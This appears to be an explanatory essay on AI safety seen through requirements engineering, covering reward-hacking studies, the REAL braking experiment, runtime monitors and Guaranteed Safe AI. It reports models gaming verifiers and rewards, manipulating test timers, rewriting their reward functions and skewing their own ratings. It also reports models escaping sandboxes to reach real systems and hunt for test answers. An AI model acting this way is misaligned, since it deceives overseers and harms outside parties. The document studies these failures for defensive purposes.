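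An agent can also influence its inputs without access to any code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model worked as a customer service agent and had to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer could rate it. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones. A company that uses the ratings to measure service assumes they come from a fair sample of customers, but here the agent chooses the sample. The company could fix this by having other software send the link after every conversation.

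The evidence that language models will rewrite their own reward functions is more limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their reward functions in less than 1% of trials, although nobody had trained them to. The review cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally, but further training against gaming did not remove the behaviour.

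### Trust assumptions

Security engineers routinely rely on assumptions that someone may try to break. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) calls these trust assumptions, which are statements about the world that an analyst accepts as true to show that a system meets a security requirement. Its method builds on Jackson's problem diagrams and divides the satisfaction argument in two. A formal outer argument derives the requirement from premises about how each part of the system behaves. Informal inner arguments support the premises and list rebuttals, which are conditions that would defeat them.

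Haley and colleagues tried the method on an air traffic control project in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, and found 12 rebuttals. One was that an aircraft might deliberately broadcast a false position, which the project considered an unacceptable terrorism risk. They therefore added equipment that locates a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers. This repair had three rebuttals of its own, including that the transmitter might be in a different aircraft. Radar would answer all three, because it shows whether something is at the reported position.

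An agent whose reward depends on its own reports is in much the same position as that aircraft, and the remedy is similar: finding a measurement the agent doesn't control, then asking what would defeat that measurement. Haley and colleagues also found that experts sometimes left assumptions unquestioned because things had always worked that way, while outsiders were more likely to ask why.

The comparison with AI is limited. In one example, Haley and colleagues make a trust assumption that developers have implemented the system correctly, and the threats they consider come from people and equipment around it. When the machine is a learned agent, it may break that assumption itself.

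### Diagnosing language models

Several studies from 2026 measure gaming in enough detail to apply the four questions. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle described some trains, labelled them eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a verifier that checked only whether the labels were correct accepted the list. Helff and colleagues therefore renamed the trains and checked each answer again, since only a real rule would still work.

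GPT-5-nano gave 368 shortcut answers and the larger GPT-5 only four. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. In training with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Models trained without such rewards gave no shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with them. The comparison is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards also gave no shortcuts.

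Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one rewarded by the original verifier and the other by the verifier that renames the trains. With the original verifier, the two scores separated after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the verifier, so the false statement in W was that an answer passes only if it is a general rule. The renaming verifier makes this statement closer to true, but a model could still list each eastbound train by its particular combination of cars, and that list would still pass after the renaming.

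The finished models' answers need a different diagnosis, because the puzzle's instruction was explicitly to give a rule that captured the underlying pattern. If that instruction is S, a model that lists names has not met S, even if the verifier accepts its answer.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small grid worlds for language models. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers want. In a boat race, the agent gets reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. After training on the observed reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth over one arrow, reaching an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without this training had an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48.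 The reward barely distinguished laps from the loop, so W was false. Before training, the smaller models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

Çağatan and Zhao also report gaming by models with no training on the grids, but those results are harder to interpret. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, and a model can't game a specification it hasn't been given. Telling one model to complete laps was enough to raise its hidden score from −9 to 22. They argue that missing instructions are not the main cause, because another model scored 48 without any, but that doesn't show why the first model scored so low.

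One of their good results also fails the diagnosis. In a grid that tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, a model scored close to the maximum because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. The requirement, R, was met, but for a reason the designers couldn't rely on elsewhere.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, five of them outside coding. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most and the Claude models least. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

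In two of the coding settings, one test expected a wrong answer. Any program that passed every test was therefore incorrect, so if S required passing them all, W and S entailed that R would fail. Telling models not to exploit the flaw helped only a little in those settings, but in a sales setting, a similar instruction almost eliminated the recording of invalid sales. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because theirs named the specific exploit and real developers would not know every exploit in advance.

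Earlier, in June 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, had reported gaming in realistic software tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, notes that METR's reported cases include models exploiting visible tests and manipulating the timer that measured them. When a model can see the tests, the assumption that only a correct program can pass them is false. The assumption that the timer is accurate is one that the model can make false by manipulating the timer.

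*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. This helps separate a false W from a failure of training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) applied this test to coding models, though not to OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen models. It gave the models hard problems in an environment that no longer leaked the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, especially on the hardest problems. The paper interprets this as a habit from earlier training environments that did leak answers. If that is right, a false assumption during training produced a machine that no longer meets S in use. Closing the loophole in the new environment makes these attempts fail, but developers would have to repair the training environments and retrain the models to stop them.

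## Testing the world assumptions and repairing the argument

Developers can look for false assumptions before a system fails in use by varying the conditions in a simulator until the system stops meeting its requirement. Bennaceur and colleagues have developed this search into a method called REAL, short for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail".

REAL treats each failure as a counterexample to the formula. Bennaceur and colleagues write the formula with ⊨ instead of ⊢, meaning that R holds in every situation where W and S hold. A single situation where W and S hold but R fails is therefore enough to refute the formula.

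### Searching for a counterexample

Their example is a car that brakes for pedestrians. A learned detector searches the camera image for pedestrians, and ordinary control code applies the brakes when the detector's confidence is high enough. R is that the car does not hit pedestrians. W includes the assumption that pedestrians are visible. S covers the training data, the detector, its confidence thresholds and the braking code, so it is broader than a specification in Jackson's sense.

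The developers first write a grammar, a set of rules for building scenarios from an actor, an environment and a behaviour. One scenario might be a child crossing from left to right in fog. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios, runs them in a driving simulator and favours those that end in a collision, late braking or needless braking. The search can only find scenarios that the grammar allows, so it will never include a pedestrian who falls over if the grammar has no rule for one.

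Next, the developers discard failures that occurred outside the operational domain. If the car hits someone in fog thicker than it was claimed to handle, the collision does not refute the formula, because W was false in that scenario. Bennaceur and colleagues place extreme fog outside the domain and the simulator's 50% fog inside it.

The developers then group the remaining failures and name the condition, or obstacle, that prevents R from holding in each group. Fog is an obstacle because it undermines the assumption that pedestrians are visible. A child's small size is a different kind of obstacle, because the child may be in plain view but take up so little of the image that the detector's confidence is too low to trigger the brakes.

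Finally, the developers revise S, R or W and run the search again. Bennaceur and colleagues do not promise that this loop will end. When they adjusted the detector to miss fewer children, for example, the car braked more often when it didn't need to.

### The braking experiment

Bennaceur and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv5s, a small image detector trained on a general collection of photographs. It was unreliable for both adults and children in 25 varied runs in the CARLA driving simulator. They then changed one condition at a time. With weather and clothing fixed, the detector recognised adults fairly stably but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to make the car brake. In 50% fog, with five runs each for adults and children, it missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late.

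They tried five repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector, YOLOv5m | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | In scenarios that had failed before, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
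| Brief retraining on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Cautious braking, which starts at 30% confidence and becomes full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 in 25 runs; the car stopped for every adult in the tests of clothing brightness |
| Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence | No measured result |

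The first four repairs change S, and the last changes R and W.

Bennaceur and colleagues say the car brakes late with the larger detector because that detector needs more processing time. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

Training on the 1,000 examples worked best, but those examples came from a dataset made with CARLA, the simulator also used for the tests. The detector may have become better at recognising CARLA's simulated children than real ones. The samples are also small. If the fog test again used five runs, a car that hit one child in three would still pass all five about 13% of the time.

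The result for cautious braking is uncertain for the same reason. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%. A car that starts braking at 30% confidence will presumably also brake more often for things that aren't pedestrians, but the results for this repair cover only collisions and successful stops.

In Bennaceur and colleagues' results, cautious braking without any retraining cut child collisions from 100% to 8%, and the larger training set alone brought collisions to zero in normal weather. They credit the drop to 8% to coordinated changes at several levels and conclude that the system needed them, but their figures don't support this.

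The researchers also acknowledge that the example has only one learned component, that no actual stakeholders took part, and that they grouped the failures by hand. They did not compare REAL with another method, and they caution that the results do not separate its effect from that of standard techniques such as retraining. The experiment therefore shows how a team could organise its repairs, but not that a team without REAL would have done worse.

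### Repairing the argument by assuming more

Revising W can take the least work of any repair, since it may need no new data or code, but it is also the easiest repair to abuse. Under ordinary entailment, adding an assumption never invalidates a proof, so developers can always fix the argument by adding assumptions that exclude the cases that break it. If W stated that all pedestrians are adults and the weather is always clear, most of the counterexamples would disappear, but children would be no safer.

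Bennaceur and colleagues include both visibility and pedestrian size in the conditions on their braking guarantee. A limit on visibility can be reasonable if the car refuses to drive when visibility is worse. A limit on size is harder to defend, because the manufacturer cannot keep small children off the road. Before accepting a narrower W, a reviewer should ask what will keep the system within it. If nothing will, the developers have weakened their guarantee and the danger is unchanged.

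### Monitoring assumptions at run time

A car can stay out of fog only if it can detect fog. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) propose working backwards from the requirement to find assumptions that would guarantee it, then having the system monitor those assumptions while it runs.

Ideally, these would be the weakest assumptions that guarantee R, meaning those that rule out the fewest situations. Seshia and colleagues expect designers to need stronger ones in practice, because the system has to check them efficiently and may have to explain them to a human operator. For the braking system, a very weak assumption would be that the detector recognises every pedestrian in the car's path. The car can't check this, because it has no record of the pedestrians it has missed. It could check whether visibility is at least 100 metres. If that were enough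 to guarantee detection, the car could rely on it, but it would then refuse to drive on some hazy days when the detector would have worked.

Seshia and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance from other objects. To determine whether it will be able to, the vehicle might track traffic lights, the speed of nearby vehicles and their drivers' driving styles. The researchers had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases, and said that making the method practical would take more research.

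Adding a monitor also changes the argument, because S now has to include what the machine does when an assumption fails, such as handing control to the driver or stopping. W needs two new statements, that the monitor detects the failure in time and that the fallback is safe in the conditions that triggered it. Stopping because of fog is reasonable in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway. A monitor can check only the assumptions that someone wrote down, so a handbrake controller whose designers had never considered air conditioning would have no monitor for it.

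### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious approach is to write W as a mathematical model and prove that the AI is safe within it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups together several research programmes that take this approach. Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

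The parts of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework correspond closely to Zave and Jackson's, although the framework does not use their letters. The world model is W. The safety specification, despite its name, is R, because it concerns what happens in the world. S has no direct counterpart, because the verifier examines the AI itself or its individual outputs, in effect proving R from W and the program in one step. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, a verifier could check only how outputs depend on inputs, not what those outputs cause.

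The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. It can also be an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The lowest level has no explicit model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data, as they mostly are for the pedestrian detector. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks next. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models proven to agree with the laws of physics. The top level again has no world model, because the safety specification covers every possible world. In Zave and Jackson's terms, S would then guarantee R without the assumptions in W, which is impossible for something like a handbrake that depends on what its driver wants.

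People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list a range of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should check that the AI is safe for each one.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, objects that this does not solve the problem. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk giving his personal views, he argues that proponents have "just moved it around a bit", because they still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large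 for existing verification tools. He still values formal verification as one method among several.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, answers both Hatfield-Dodds and a similar critique by Andrew Dickson. One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had formally checked its software for certain bugs, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely or that a short circuit wouldn't disable its computer.

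The defence is that, although every guarantee is about a model, a model can be true without being exact. A model might consist only of the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the real temperature always does, any proof that relies on this limit remains valid, even though the model doesn't predict the exact value. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and possibly for some things that can't.

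This works if the model is still narrow enough to support a useful proof. A sound model of the handbrake could allow the motor to speed up for any reason. That model holds even on hot days, but under it no controller relying on the motor alone can guarantee R. This result is useful for the handbrake because it shows designers that they need to fit a button. For city traffic, a model in which any pedestrian may step out at any moment could rule out driving altogether. Seshia and colleagues warned in 2017 that overapproximating such an environment would probably produce too many false alarms to be useful. Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

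The defence also relies on monitoring. If observations depart from the model, the system can switch to a simpler, more conservative controller. The verifier then only has to show that, over the next few steps, the advanced controller will not put the system in a state from which the simple one can't recover. This is easier than proving that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely, but it depends on having a safe state to return to. A power grid may have one, but there is no obvious equivalent once an AI has published dangerous information.

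Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they reply that a guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved the AI safe for n steps in the model, the AI should be safe in the real world for those steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only about 37%. The guarantee therefore depends on ε, which no proof inside the model can establish, so Hatfield-Dodds is right on this point that the difficulty has moved.

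It is also not enough for ε to be small on average. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a planner searching for the best action can favour actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically. An error that would rarely matter if the AI acted at random can therefore matter often when the AI searches for actions that look good. Agents exploit flawed rewards in the same way, but here the flaw is in the world model.

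Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover every relevant consequence of anything the AI might do, while the AI only needs to predict the consequences of its own plan. People might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

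Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Threat modelling has assumptions too, and a written W gives critics something specific to attack. But this supports writing W down, which people can do without a complete mathematical model or a proof.

### Where the programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

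ARIA cancelled a strand of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have developed specialised AI. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that ARIA expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for the strand went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will finish at the end of 2027.

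One project under consideration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for moving towards software. The move also makes W easier to write, because much of a firewall's environment is other digital systems that follow written rules.

Under the plan, people still need to check the assumptions behind a proof. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

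### The requirement gap and the model gap

A valid proof can also mislead because R may not be what people want, a problem that the dispute over world models leaves out. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, September 2026) treats the two problems separately. The requirement gap is the difference between what people intend and the requirements they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the description of it that developers use in testing or proof. The paper cites Zave and Jackson but uses W for the real world itself and M for what W represents in their formula.

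In their main example, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster by not saving the data. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them when asked. There was a requirement gap because the written requirements did not include a rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. There was also a model gap because the benchmark used predictable values as if they were representative of real ones. Unpredictable test values would have exposed the trick, but the requirement would still have been missing.

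Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, in which a program violates the written requirements even under the assumed conditions and the tests don't detect the violation. A formal proof can close this gap but not the other two. Developers who try to close the model gap by describing the world in more detail only produce another model that might be wrong. Krentsel and colleagues agree with Hatfield-Dodds on this point, except in narrow cases. For example, developers of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can state the correct answer for every input and close both gaps, as long as they care only about the arithmetic and not about heat, timing or faults.

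Some recent failures involved assumptions about the test environment. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown flaw in its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. The testers had assumed the sandbox was isolated. In three of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models reached real organisations' systems through a misconfigured environment, although they had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. Krentsel and colleagues recommend checking isolation before a test starts, and requiring agents to stop and ask for help when their surroundings contradict what they have been told.

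Adding more AI reviewers won't close either gap if they all work from the same requirements and description of the world. Monitors that an AI derives from those documents can have the same omissions. New evidence has to come from outside the documents. For the requirement gap, this means asking people, ideally about specific cases. For example, an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 should ask before approving its first refund above $1,000. For the model gap, it means testing in increasingly realistic conditions, starting with simulations and ending with a release to a small group of users. The braking experiment went no further than simulation.
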